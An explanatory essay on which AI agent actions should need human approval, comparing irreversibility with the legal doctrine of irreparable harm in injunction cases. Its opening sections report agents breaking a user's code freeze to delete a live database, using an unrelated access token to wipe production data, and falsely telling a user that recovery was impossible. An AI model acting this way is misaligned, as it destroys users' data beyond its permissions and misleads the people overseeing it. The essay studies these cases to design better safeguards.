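# Deciding which AI agent actions need human approval: lessons from irreparable harm and irreversible damage in law

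## What does it mean to gate an AI agent's actions by irreversibility?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Each action is a tool call, a single request to a piece of software, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares ordinary language models to copilots, which produce content when a user asks for it, and agents to autopilots, which plan and act towards a goal on the user's behalf. An approval gate is a rule that pauses an agent before certain actions until a person allows or refuses them.

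Gating by irreversibility is one way of choosing which actions need human approval. The agent proceeds on its own with actions that someone could later undo, and waits for a person's approval before taking any others. An action counts as irreversible if nobody can restore the prior state within the time that matters. In the best-known accident of this kind, both the agent and its user were wrong about whether the prior state could be restored, though that seems like a plain question of fact.

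### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which lets customers make software by describing it in ordinary language. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

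When Lemkin wanted the data back, the agent wrongly told him that every version was gone and that rollback, the function that returns an application to an earlier checkpoint, did not cover databases. Lemkin announced the deletion on July 18 and posted on July 19 that the rollback had worked, in a message included in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's own quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also confirmed that backups and a one-click restore existed, according to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*. Lemkin recovered the records, so his permanent losses were mostly time and confidence in the product.

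Lemkin had the authority to stop the deletion and had already used it by telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. But an instruction typed into a chat does not gate the agent's actions, because nothing in the software prevents the agent from acting while the person decides. On July 20 he tried to impose a freeze again, the agent broke it within seconds, and he concluded that users of such services have no way to enforce one. Replit, however, could have prevented the deletion. Masad called it unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

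Lemkin's position seems common. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to halt agentic systems, while in cases of informational or economic harm they more often lacked legal authority.

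The Replit deletion was reversible, so a gate that correctly applied irreversibility as its only criterion would have let it through.

### One command, several outcomes

No one can tell from the tool call alone whether a deletion is reversible. An incident involving Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and data, showed this in April 2026.

On April 24 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, hit a credential problem in a test environment. It found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume on Railway that held PocketOS's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is based on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who said that Railway's system required no confirmation and that the backups were deleted too. Some rental companies could not find records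 for people arriving to pick up cars.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account of the incident. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The agent instead deleted the volume with a command sent from one program to another, which took effect immediately with no way to undo it. Railway nevertheless recovered the data, and it has since given such commands the same 48-hour window.

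Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer used the same command on the wrong volume. When antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. No one in the thread reports a recovery or mentions the offsite disaster backups that, according to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps whether or not customers set up their own. A third customer, docrocket-mad, had heard about the PocketOS rescue and hoped for the same in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. In this case, a command run inside the database had deleted the data but left the volume intact, and the customer was told that Railway's safeguards did not cover this kind of loss.

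So the same command was irreversible for one customer but turned out to be reversible for another. Whether it could be undone depended on the route the command took, what copies existed, and probably how hard someone at the hosting company looked for them.

Recovery can also be partial or late. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost years of course data to an agent's mistake. Amazon's cloud division restored it within 24 hours, but only after he upgraded to a plan with faster support. In a July 2026 case, an agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups rescued only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Even a full recovery may be no use to a driver standing at a rental counter if it comes two days later,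 so the definition of irreversibility has to include the time within which recovery matters.

### What it costs to ask

Having a person approve every action takes too much attention, though a cautious designer might prefer it when irreversibility is this hard to establish. Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls in an afternoon and a person needs 20 seconds to read each request properly. That comes to more than two hours of reading, which is a good part of the time the agent was supposed to save. In practice people stop reading long before that and click "allow" (approval fatigue), or they switch the requests off. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can decide which actions need their permission, but Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that some let it do more on its own, partly to save time. Grigorev, for example, let the agent both make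 and execute the changes to his site, and wrote afterwards that he had thereby removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Perez describes the same tension with the red stop button on an escalator. The button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man later died. The button can also fail because somebody presses it without cause, since a sudden halt can injure people. An important difference is that an approval gate stops the agent by default and needs a person to start it again. This guards against bystanders who do nothing, but it also means that a gate usually fails by stopping the agent needlessly.

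A little arithmetic shows what a designer is trading. Let *p* be the chance that a given tool call is a mistake, *d* the chance that a person who sees the request would notice, *L* the loss if the mistake goes through, and *c* the cost of interrupting the person. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If an engineer's time costs $90 an hour, a 20-second interruption costs 50 cents. If one call in a thousand is a mistake and the engineer would catch half of the mistakes, asking pays only when the loss from a mistake exceeds $1,000. Deleting a live customer database would cost far more than that. Deleting a volume that the engineer can restore in ten minutes would cost only $15, provided that somebody notices before the 48 hours run out. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why irreversibility appeals to designers as a test. When an action can be undone, *L* shrinks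 from the full value of the thing to the cost of the repair plus whatever goes wrong in the meantime, which is very little for most of what an agent does.

The formula has a weak spot in *d*. It falls as requests pile up, so each unnecessary question makes the necessary ones less useful.

The gate should also apply to the tool call, not the task. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent had a clerical task, but a year of lecture notes was lost too. Nobody would reasonably have marked page numbering as dangerous, but a rule about deleting files might have caught the deletion.

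### Irreversible, severe, unauthorised, uncertain

Reports of these accidents tend to conflate four properties of an action, each of which can occur without the others. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the prior state in time. It is severe if it does a lot of harm, whether or not the harm lasts. It is unauthorised if it goes beyond what the person in charge permitted, and uncertain if nobody can predict what it will do.

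- **Irreversible only.** A user asks an agent to confirm a lunch booking by email, and it does. Nobody can unsend the email, but it harms no one, the user wanted it sent, and its effect was obvious in advance.
- **Severe only.** A retailer has its agent close the online shop for a planned day of maintenance. This costs a great deal of money. The retailer chose it, though, has a fair idea of the cost, and can reopen the shop with one command.
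- **Unauthorised only.** An agent with permission to read a shared folder, and nothing more, renames a file in it. Anyone can rename it back, and it hardly matters if they don't.
- **Uncertain only.** An engineer tells an agent to try an unfamiliar upgrade on a disposable copy of a database, to find out what breaks. Nobody knows what will happen, which is the reason for trying, and the engineer throws the copy away afterwards.

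Calling the retailer's case reversible needs some defence, because the retailer can't recover the day's lost sales. But if lost income counted as an irreversible change, nearly every costly action would be irreversible, and the category wouldn't help tell actions apart. It seems better to ask whether someone can restore the thing the agent acted on and to count the lost income under severity, a choice similar to one that judges face.

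Three of the four properties affect the calculation above. Severity sets the size of *L*, irreversibility determines how much of *L* remains after someone notices the mistake, and uncertainty raises *p*. The fourth, authority, is not part of the calculation. The decision was Lemkin's and he had said no, so the agent's action would have been wrong even if the rollback had taken one second.

The four call for different remedies, and an approval gate is often not the best of them. Lack of authority can be handled by limiting the agent's access. The token that the PocketOS agent found gave access to everything in the account, but Railway also offers tokens that work only for a single project or for one environment within it. A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to approve or refuse it. Uncertainty can be handled by trying the action on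 a disposable copy first, and an irreversible action can sometimes be made reversible. After his accident, Grigorev set up more backups in more places, tested daily that he could restore them and switched on deletion protection. According to TechRepublic, he changed nothing about the agent itself. An approval gate is for actions that these measures can't cover, such as sending an email or paying a stranger.

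### Why look to law

Kolt lists as an open question whether agents should periodically seek the user's consent and, if so, "in which circumstances and how often". Designers have begun to answer it, but few of their answers are more than a couple of years old. Courts have been deciding for much longer when to stop someone before the facts are established.

The closest parallel is the preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party before the court has decided the merits (the question of who is legally right). That decision can take years. If the judge waits for it, one side may knock down a building or publish a secret, leaving nothing to protect, but an injunction may restrain someone who was entitled to go ahead. Courts choose partly by asking about irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment, usually an award of money, could not adequately put right. An irreversible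 change can cause harm that is reparable in this sense. For example, burned timber cannot be restored, but if it was ordinary timber, the owner can use the money awarded to buy more.

Environmental law deals with a different kind of ignorance. The judge does not yet know who is right, whereas the official who reviews a proposed dam or mine may know perfectly well who is entitled to build it and not know what it will do to the river. Here the best-known idea is the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible damage. (The "or" puts severity and irreversibility side by side, as two separate reasons to act.)

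A person at an approval gate can be unsure both whether the agent is allowed to act and what the action would affect. When the PocketOS agent sent its command, nobody had established that the agent was allowed to delete anything, and it was guessing about what the volume contained.

The comparison is far from perfect. A judge usually hears from both sides and has days or weeks to decide, while the person at a gate may have a few seconds and a line of text. The only description of the action may come from the agent that proposed it, and after the Replit deletion, the agent's description was wrong. A test that a court applies to one dispute at a time could also fail when software has to apply it thousands of times a day, for the same reason that Kolt doubts conventional monitoring will work for agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

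The value of borrowing the legal tests depends on whether they can sort agent actions, so that a person must approve the payment to a stranger but not the renaming of a file, and on whether their faults would carry over. Lawyers complain that irreparable harm is vague and that litigants abuse it, and a designer who writes "ask before anything irreversible" into an approval rule may invite the same complaints.

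## What do courts count as irreparable harm?

Irreparable harm began as a rule about which court a person should go to. In medieval England, the common law courts mostly awarded money (damages) to people who proved they had been wronged, rather than ordering the wrongdoer to undo the wrong. People whom money would not help petitioned the king's chancellor, and these petitions led to a second kind of court, the Chancery, which applied principles known as equity. The chancellor could order a particular person to hand over a deed or stop felling trees, and could jail anyone who disobeyed. To avoid conflict with the common law courts, he stepped in only if the plaintiff had "no adequate remedy at law", which usually meant that damages would not be enough. Irreparable harm (American judges often write "irreparable injury") is the same condition, described by the harm to the plaintiff instead of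 the remedy.

Most American courts of law and equity have now merged. In *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, Bray (2015) recounts how new federal rules merged the procedures of law and equity in 1938, and counts only seven states that still kept some division between the two. The irreparable harm requirement remained after the courts merged. In eleven cases between 1999 and 2014, the US Supreme Court reinforced the line between legal and equitable remedies, mostly by appealing to tradition. Bray found "tradition" or a related word fourteen times in one eight-page opinion.

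### The American tests

The opinion was *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full. MercExchange held a patent on a way of running an online marketplace, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused to order eBay to stop, pointing out that MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially itself. The appeals court reversed that decision under a general rule that patent owners who win get an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected both shortcuts and sent the case back. A plaintiff who has won and wants a permanent injunction, it held, must show that

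1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. legal remedies such as money damages are inadequate to compensate for that injury;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order; and
4. the order would not harm the public interest.

The first two items look like the same item. In *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, Boudreaux (2025) objects that the older principle was the inadequacy of damages, and that the Court made irreparable injury a separate requirement. He thinks the Court confused permanent injunctions, which are a remedy, with preliminary ones, which are a procedural device.

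Two concurring opinions in *eBay* are more useful on what "irreparable harm" means. Chief Justice Roberts observed that since the early nineteenth century courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases where they found infringement. He attributed this to how hard it is to protect a right to exclude others by awarding money. Justice Kennedy replied that some firms now hold patents mainly to collect licence fees. Such a firm can use the threat of an injunction to extract a very high price, and damages may well be enough to compensate it. On Kennedy's view, then, an infringement that would do irreparable harm to a manufacturer could be reparable for a licensing firm, because the two hold patents for different purposes.

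A court rules on a preliminary injunction before the case has been decided, so it has to predict whether the plaintiff will win. The test comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), which *A Mild Winter* (2013) describes as the first case in which the Supreme Court endorsed a four-factor version. The plaintiff must be likely to succeed on the merits and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of equities must favour the plaintiff, and the order must be in the public interest.

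### Money that nobody can collect

None of these tests includes irreversibility. Harm that a payment would cure completely can still be irreparable if nobody will make the payment.

In 1993, new Canadian regulations required larger health warnings on cigarette packets. Two tobacco companies that were already challenging the underlying statute asked to be excused from complying until the Supreme Court of Canada had ruled. Redesigning the packaging would cost the industry about $30 million. In *RJR -- MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)*, Canada's leading case on irreparable harm, Sopinka and Cory (1994) accepted that such a loss would not usually be irreparable between private parties, since the loser could pay it back. But it is much harder for a company to recover money from the government after winning a constitutional case. The judges therefore held that the harm was irreparable,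 even though each company earned well over $50 million a year and could absorb the cost. Irreparable, they wrote, "refers to the nature of the harm suffered rather than its magnitude". They still refused the companies' request, because they gave more weight to public health.

American judges disagree about whether a small financial loss counts as irreparable when the law offers no way to recover it. People who challenge a federal regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act cannot recover damages, because the government is immune. The law firm Eckland & Blando argues in a 2024 article on Mondaq that any loss from an unlawful regulation is therefore irreparable, whether it is one cent or a million dollars. The firm had just won on this point for a group of Massachusetts lobstermen, although the judge issued no injunction, trusting the government to obey the ruling. Several federal judges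 in Washington, however, consider the size of the loss and often require one that could put the challenger out of business.

The lobstermen's lawyers were arguing for their clients, but their logic seems right. If irreparability depends on the kind of harm, the judge should consider its size later, when weighing it against the harm to the other side. The Washington judges have a practical worry, though. Nearly every regulation costs somebody money, so almost any challenger could pass a test that counted every unrecoverable loss, however small.

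A financial loss can also be irreparable if the defendant will have no money left by the time of judgment, because the claimant could no more collect damages than from an immune government. The Canadian judges added that a defendant's poverty does not automatically make the harm irreparable. This seems sensible, since otherwise poor defendants would face injunctions that rich ones would not.

A defendant can also make some irreparable harm reparable. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) describes the "no-injunction bond", under which the defendant puts up security for whatever the plaintiff may lose while the case runs. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted one in a patent dispute in 1929. The bond guarantees the money, so harm that was irreparable only because payment was in doubt becomes reparable. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour window made it possible to undo a deletion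 that would have been irreversible the day before.

### Things that are gone but replaceable

The opposite and more familiar case is an irreversible change whose harm money can repair. Suppose a neighbour's burst pipe soaks two hundred bags of cement in a builder's yard. The cement sets and nobody can turn it back into powder, but the builder can buy two hundred more bags and bill the neighbour for them.

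Money normally compensates the builder because replacement cement is for sale. But during a cement shortage, a cheque that arrives next year won't help a builder who must finish a flood wall by Friday, even though cement is no more unusual than before. Whether a loss is reparable can depend on what is for sale nearby and how soon the plaintiff needs it, just as the reversibility of a deleted database depended on who had copies.

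### What money cannot replace

Rendleman (1981) notes in *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction* that judges know money is only a substitute and cannot restore or replace the plaintiff's right. If judges applied this strictly, every harm would be irreparable. In practice, they have come to count some recurring kinds of loss as irreparable, with different reasons for each.

The loss of unique property is the oldest category of irreparable harm. Bray's examples are that a defendant might sell the disputed pet, tear down the disputed house or export the disputed Vermeer during the lawsuit. The plaintiff could not buy a replacement for the Vermeer. Courts have traditionally treated land in general as unique too, even suburban plots that a stranger could not tell apart.

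Disclosure of a secret cannot be undone. A company that sues to keep a formula confidential wants a final order forbidding disclosure. If the defendant publishes the formula before the case ends, that order is pointless, because competitors who have read the formula will not forget it. Judges have long worried about this, and Bray cites *Gee v. Pritchard*, an 1818 English case about confidential material.

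Lost goodwill, meaning customers' lost inclination to come back, counts as irreparable largely because nobody knows the size of the loss. Money can replace the income a company loses when customers leave for a rival, but nobody can say how many of those customers would have stayed or for how long. The Canadian court included permanent market loss and lasting damage to a business's reputation in its list of irreparable harms because they are hard to quantify. Lost goodwill may not even be irreversible, since customers sometimes return.

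Constitutional rights have no price either, and many are tied to a particular occasion. If the police stop someone from marching on the eve of an election, that person can't hold the same march after the vote. According to Prison Legal News' *First Amendment Injuries Are Irreparable for PI Purposes*, one federal appeals court is more willing to presume irreparable harm when a rule directly limits speech. Crain, Hart and Edelman's *How 3rd Circ. Raised Bar For Constitutional Case Injunctions* (2024) reports that some other courts, including the federal appeals court in Washington, go much further and treat every constitutional violation as irreparable, while plaintiffs in other kinds of case must bring evidence of actual harm.

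In July 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, refused to apply this presumption in a challenge to the state's gun laws. Judge Bibas began the court's opinion by saying that a preliminary injunction "is not a shortcut to the merits". DiSarro (2012) had already argued against the presumption in *A Farewell to Harms*, and doubted that it even saves courts much time. A lost march is called irreparable because the date passes. A presumption that covers all constitutional claims applies even when that reason is absent, so it will also protect people who could wait a year for judgment without losing anything they care about.

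Harm to health and life can count as irreparable even though courts often award damages for injury and death. They award damages because, once someone has lost a leg, money is all a court can give. A judge who hears the case before the accident can try to prevent it, and few would tell a plaintiff to accept the injury and sue afterwards.

Environmental loss combines several of these reasons. The Canadian judges' example of a permanent loss of natural resources came from a 1985 case in British Columbia. An old forest takes centuries to grow back, so felling it is irreversible for anyone now alive. As with burned timber, that alone wouldn't make the harm irreparable. But the people who sue to save a forest often don't own it and don't want timber, so money wouldn't replace what they would lose.

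### Does the rule decide anything?

With a list this long, judges may be able to find irreparable harm whenever they want to. Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies, tested this suspicion by surveying more than 1,400 cases. In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991), he concluded that the rule was dead.

The textbook rule is that a court won't forbid a harm if damages awarded afterwards would be an adequate remedy. Laycock argues that courts in those cases treat damages as adequate only if the plaintiff can use them to replace the specific thing lost. By that standard, damages are inadequate for nearly every plaintiff who asks for an injunction, since someone who could buy an equivalent has little reason to spend years in court over the original. A judge who wants to grant a final injunction can therefore almost always call the harm irreparable. Judges who refuse one may cite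 the rule, but they have some other reason, such as deference to another authority or a wish to avoid over-enforcing the plaintiff's right, and Laycock wanted them to state it.

In *eBay*, the Supreme Court made irreparable injury the first thing a winning plaintiff must prove, which seems to count against Laycock's account. Bray's 2015 article quotes Laycock calling the decision "a spectacular example of the confusion" that follows when nobody in a case specialises in remedies. Kennedy's concurrence fits Laycock's account quite well. Money can compensate a firm that only ever wanted licence fees, so its damages are adequate by Laycock's standard. Kennedy worried about the firm's power to demand far more than the patent was worth, which is a concern about hardship to the defendant. Still, such a firm wants an injunction even though it has lost only money, so the irreparable injury rule can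 affect the outcome there, even if it has little effect elsewhere.

Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, describes preliminary injunctions as "hold in place" orders, which stop the parties from making the court's eventual remedy less effective. In his view, irreparable harm is central to this purpose. The judge doesn't yet know who is right, and wants to still be able to give a useful remedy after finding out.

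At the end of a case, the court asks whether money would do as well as an order. Before judgment, it asks whether anything it could do later, by order or award, would do as well as acting now. Suppose two neighbours dispute a strip of garden, and one of them puts a shed on it. The other may have a strong claim to a final order, because land is unique and money is a poor substitute for it. But there is little need to act before trial, because the judge can order the shed's removal afterwards. There is more reason to act early if the neighbour is about to cut down a two-hundred-year-old oak on the strip, because no later order could bring it back.

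Bray's 2026 article makes the same point, counting only the losses that the plaintiff could not recover by winning. It cites Laycock's book, *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, in support. That book has a separate chapter on preliminary relief, and the two scholars disagree less than its title suggests. Laycock's evidence is strongest for final remedies, where judges know who is in the right and rarely need the rule. Bray defends the rule for preliminary relief, when judges don't yet know. He also complains that federal judges are abandoning it at that stage by letting their guess about who will win decide nearly everything. If he is right, the rule is losing influence at the one stage where it has an obvious purpose.

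### Other countries' versions

English judges reach a similar result by asking about damages first. In the leading judgment, *American Cyanamid Co -v- Ethicon Ltd* (Diplock, 1975), a company with a patent on absorbable surgical stitches wanted to keep a much larger competitor off the market until trial. Lord Diplock held that the plaintiff needs to show only that there is a serious question to be tried, and that the court should then consider whether damages would compensate the plaintiff adequately. If they would, and the defendant could afford to pay them, the court should normally refuse the injunction, however strong the claim looks. Damages would not have been adequate in this case, because the patent owner had won about 15 per cent of the British market and was still growing, and its rival, which supplied 80 per cent, could have taken away its chance to grow further in the two or three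 years before trial. English courts still use this approach. A deputy judge applied it in March 2025 in *AstraZeneca v Glenmark*, a dispute over a drug launch.

Canada based its three-stage test on Diplock's judgment but made irreparable harm a separate stage, between the serious question and the comparison of harms. In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule in Canada*, Crerar blames this separate stage for confusion in the case law, because "irreparable harm" has so many meanings.

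To have a measure suspended before judgment, an applicant to the European Union's courts must show a risk of damage that is both serious and irreparable, so a small loss does not qualify even if it could never be made good. Financial loss normally does not qualify either, unless it threatens the applicant's survival or otherwise could not be compensated later. The Canadian judges did not consider the size of the harm at this stage. The old English equity courts were looser than either. *The Preliminary Injunction Standard* quotes a description of their orders as protection from "irreparable or at least from serious damage". Under that description, a large harm could qualify even if a later judgment could put it right.

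The table sorts six ordinary harms by whether they are irreversible and whether a court would probably call them irreparable. It assumes the defendant can pay, except in the case of the failing company.

| Harm | Irreversible? | Irreparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water ruins a builder's cement | Yes | No, unless there is a shortage | Damages buy the same cement elsewhere |
| An employer withholds three months' wages | No | Usually not | The employer can pay them later, with interest |
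| A failing company keeps a customer's deposit | No, a refund would cure it | Often | By the time of judgment there may be nobody to collect from |
| A rival's copied product draws customers away | Perhaps not, as they may return | Often | Nobody can tell how many would have stayed |
| A former employee publishes a secret formula | Yes | Yes | Competitors cannot unlearn it |
| Police ban a march until after the election it concerns | Yes | Yes | The occasion passes, and it has no market price |

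## What proof of irreparable harm do courts require?

A plaintiff who asks for a preliminary injunction has to prove that the harm would be irreparable and that it will probably happen before the court decides the case. Naming a recognised category of harm, such as lost goodwill or a published secret, helps prove only that the harm would be irreparable. Some plaintiffs lose because they have no evidence that the harm is likely to happen, even though everyone agrees it would be irreparable.

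The drug company Takeda argued that every sale by its rival Mylan would replace one of Takeda's own, and would probably lower prices permanently. The federal appeals court that hears patent cases accepted that such harms can be irreparable, but Takeda lost because it had offered only a general assertion that they would occur. Jarosz, Contreras and Vigil (2023), who discuss the case in *Preliminary Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, note that some judges have required the defendant to prove that the harm is measurable and therefore reparable. A long line of decisions, however, puts the burden on the plaintiff.

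### Likely, not merely possible

In early 2007 the US Navy had scheduled fourteen training exercises off southern California to practise finding submarines with sonar. At least 37 species of marine mammals use those waters. The environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and several others sued, arguing that the Navy should first have prepared an environmental impact statement, the detailed study that US law requires before major federal actions with significant environmental effects. Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs* reproduces the Supreme Court's majority opinion in the case, *Winter v. NRDC* (2008).

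The evidence of harm was ambiguous. The Navy had used sonar there for forty years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. The plaintiffs replied that the Navy might not notice an injured beaked whale, because beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface. They also pointed to mass strandings elsewhere that people had associated with sonar. The Navy's models predicted eight physical injuries a year to common dolphins, which the Navy thought lookouts could prevent, and 274 disturbances a year to beaked whales. The Navy expected none of those disturbances to cause permanent injury, but counted them as physical injuries to be cautious. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calculated 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances from the Navy's figures.

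The US Supreme Court (2008) required plaintiffs seeking an injunction to show that irreparable injury is likely without one. The lower courts had required plaintiffs with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court called too lenient. It reasoned that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy, which a court should grant only on a clear showing.

The majority in *Winter* never decided whether the plaintiffs had met that standard, although the case is famous for it. The majority did criticise the trial judge's finding that harm was nearly certain. The Navy was by then contesting only two of the judge's six restrictions, and the majority said the judge should have asked how much harm was still likely with the other four in force. But the Navy won because the majority thought the need for realistic training plainly outweighed any irreparable injury the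 plaintiffs could have shown.

The Navy was also making predictions, which the Ninth Circuit dismissed as speculative because the Navy had never trained under the contested restrictions. The Supreme Court answered that this is almost always true when a plaintiff wants to change what a defendant does, and it deferred to the sworn predictions of senior officers. That deference looks uneven, since the plaintiffs' experts got none. The majority based it on the officers' military expertise, so an ordinary company probably could not count on it.

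The Third Circuit requires that irreparable harm be more likely than not, according to a decision that Jarosz and colleagues quote. That standard would cover a 60% chance of a modest permanent loss but not a 30% chance of losing everything. A designer who multiplies the chance of a mistake by the size of the loss would rank the second risk higher.

### Certain, great and imminent

The federal appeals court in Washington had used stricter language in 1985, in *Wisconsin Gas Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Justia). Three gas pipeline companies asked the court to suspend new federal orders while it reviewed them. The orders stopped the companies from enforcing contract terms that required customers to pay for, or take, a minimum amount of gas.

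The judges held that an injury must be "both certain and great", and so imminent that the need for relief is clear. A company could prove this by showing that the harm had happened before and was likely to recur, or that it was certain to happen soon. It also had to show that the harm would result directly from the action it wanted the court to stop.

The pipelines' main argument depended on a series of uncertain events. If customers bought less gas and the pipelines could not find other buyers, they might have to pay their own suppliers for gas they did not take. They would then lose that money if they could not use up the payments by taking extra gas in later years. Neither of the two companies that made this argument claimed to have looked for other buyers and failed, or had evidence that any pipeline had ever forfeited such a payment. One conceded that a customer was taking more gas than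 its contract required. The judges called the requests an abuse of the judicial process.

Chains like this are persuasive because each step sounds probable. Suppose a chain has four steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The chance that all four happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, which is too low even for the Third Circuit's reading of "likely".

The judges can't have meant "certain" literally, because nobody can be certain about the future and they also accepted past harm that was likely to recur. In practice, the formula mostly requires evidence. Some judges in Washington refuse to call a loss irreparable unless it could put a company out of business. The 1985 opinion set that threshold for financial losses that a company could recover later. Judges who apply it to unrecoverable losses go further than the opinion did, although the word "great" in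 the formula gives them some support.

### Sworn statements and delay

At this stage, most of the evidence is written. In *Winter*, the plaintiffs filed declarations (statements signed under penalty of perjury) saying that they watched, photographed and studied whales, and that sonar would interfere with this. The Navy filed declarations from an admiral and other officers about how a sonar shutdown would affect an exercise. Parties also hire experts to estimate lost sales or to test a product for security flaws.

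Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is strictest about emergencies. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction only after the other side has had notice. A temporary restraining order can come without notice, but only if

- a sworn statement or sworn complaint gives specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can respond; and
- the plaintiff's lawyer certifies in writing what efforts he or she made to give notice, and why the court should not require it.

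The judge must then record the date and hour, describe the injury and explain why it is irreparable. The order lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. The other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. So when the court has heard only from the plaintiff, the plaintiff must be more specific and gets a shorter order. This seems sensible, because a one-sided account is more likely to leave something out.

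A judge may also infer from a plaintiff's long delay that the harm is bearable, since someone facing irreparable harm would be expected to hurry. In *Harley's Hope Foundation v. Harley's Dream*, a 2022 trademark case that Jarosz and colleagues cite, the plaintiff sued three years after learning of the conduct and eight months after demanding that it stop. Trademark law presumes irreparable harm once a plaintiff shows that customers are likely to be confused, but the judge held that this delay rebutted the presumption.

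The inference can be unfair, because the plaintiff may have spent those months negotiating, or the harm may have been trivial at first and grown. A judge who ignores these explanations gives people a reason to sue before trying to settle.

### Presumptions of harm and their retreat

A presumption of irreparable harm, like the one some courts apply to constitutional violations, relieves the plaintiff of much of the burden of proving that harm. Courts used to presume irreparable harm when patent owners clearly showed that their patent was valid and infringed, but the *eBay* decision effectively ended that presumption. Environmental plaintiffs had a similar advantage in the Ninth Circuit until the Supreme Court removed it in two steps.

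In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), Alaska Native villages wanted to halt offshore oil exploration, arguing that the government had leased the seabed without following a statute that protects subsistence hunting and fishing. The Ninth Circuit presumed irreparable damage, as it usually did when an agency had not thoroughly studied a project's environmental effects. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption. The statute's purpose was to protect hunting and fishing, and the trial judge had found that exploration would not significantly restrict them.

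The justices added, though, that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, which is often permanent or at least long-lasting. If such injury is likely enough, the balance of harms will usually favour an injunction. An environmental plaintiff can therefore still easily show that damage to a habitat would be irreparable, but after *Amoco* it can no longer rely on a presumption that the damage would occur.

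*Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. The Department of Agriculture had lifted its restrictions on the crop without preparing an environmental impact statement, and growers of conventional alfalfa feared that the engineered gene would spread to their own plants. A trial judge barred almost all new planting until the department finished the study. The Supreme Court held that courts may not presume that an injunction is the right remedy for a missing study, and that the growers had to satisfy the four-part test from *eBay*. They failed partly because the department might allow planting only on a small scale and far from other growers' fields, and they could return to court if even that threatened them.

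These decisions create a difficulty for environmental plaintiffs, who must prove what a project will do when their complaint is that nobody has studied its effects. The majority in *Winter* acknowledged that a missing study can leave people with little or no information about the harm. It also thought it relevant that the Navy's sonar was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. The Navy had forty years of experience and had written a 293-page assessment. A court might therefore ask for less proof when an activity is new, although the majority did not say how much less.

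### How often plaintiffs succeed

Jarosz and colleagues collected 211 published rulings from 2013 to 2020 in which a trial judge decided whether to grant a preliminary injunction to the owner of a utility patent, which covers how an invention works. Judges granted 59 injunctions, or 28%. In all 59 cases, the judge found that the patent owner was likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm. When judges refused an injunction, they found for the defendant on harm in 93% of the rulings that decided that issue, and on the merits in 75% of those that decided the merits.

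The successful patent owners most often proved lost sales or market share (75% of them), damage to their reputation (59%) and falling prices (58%). Proving more types of harm seemed to help. Judges found irreparable harm in 5 of the 15 cases where the owner established only one type, and in all 19 where the owner established four. Judges counted timing in the owner's favour in about a third of the successful requests, and against the owner in about a fifth of the refusals.

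In the study, the odds that a judge found irreparable harm were about 118 times higher when the owner had proved an irreparable effect on prices. This figure is little help in understanding what evidence persuades judges, because a judge who has decided that the damage to prices is irreparable has almost decided the whole question.

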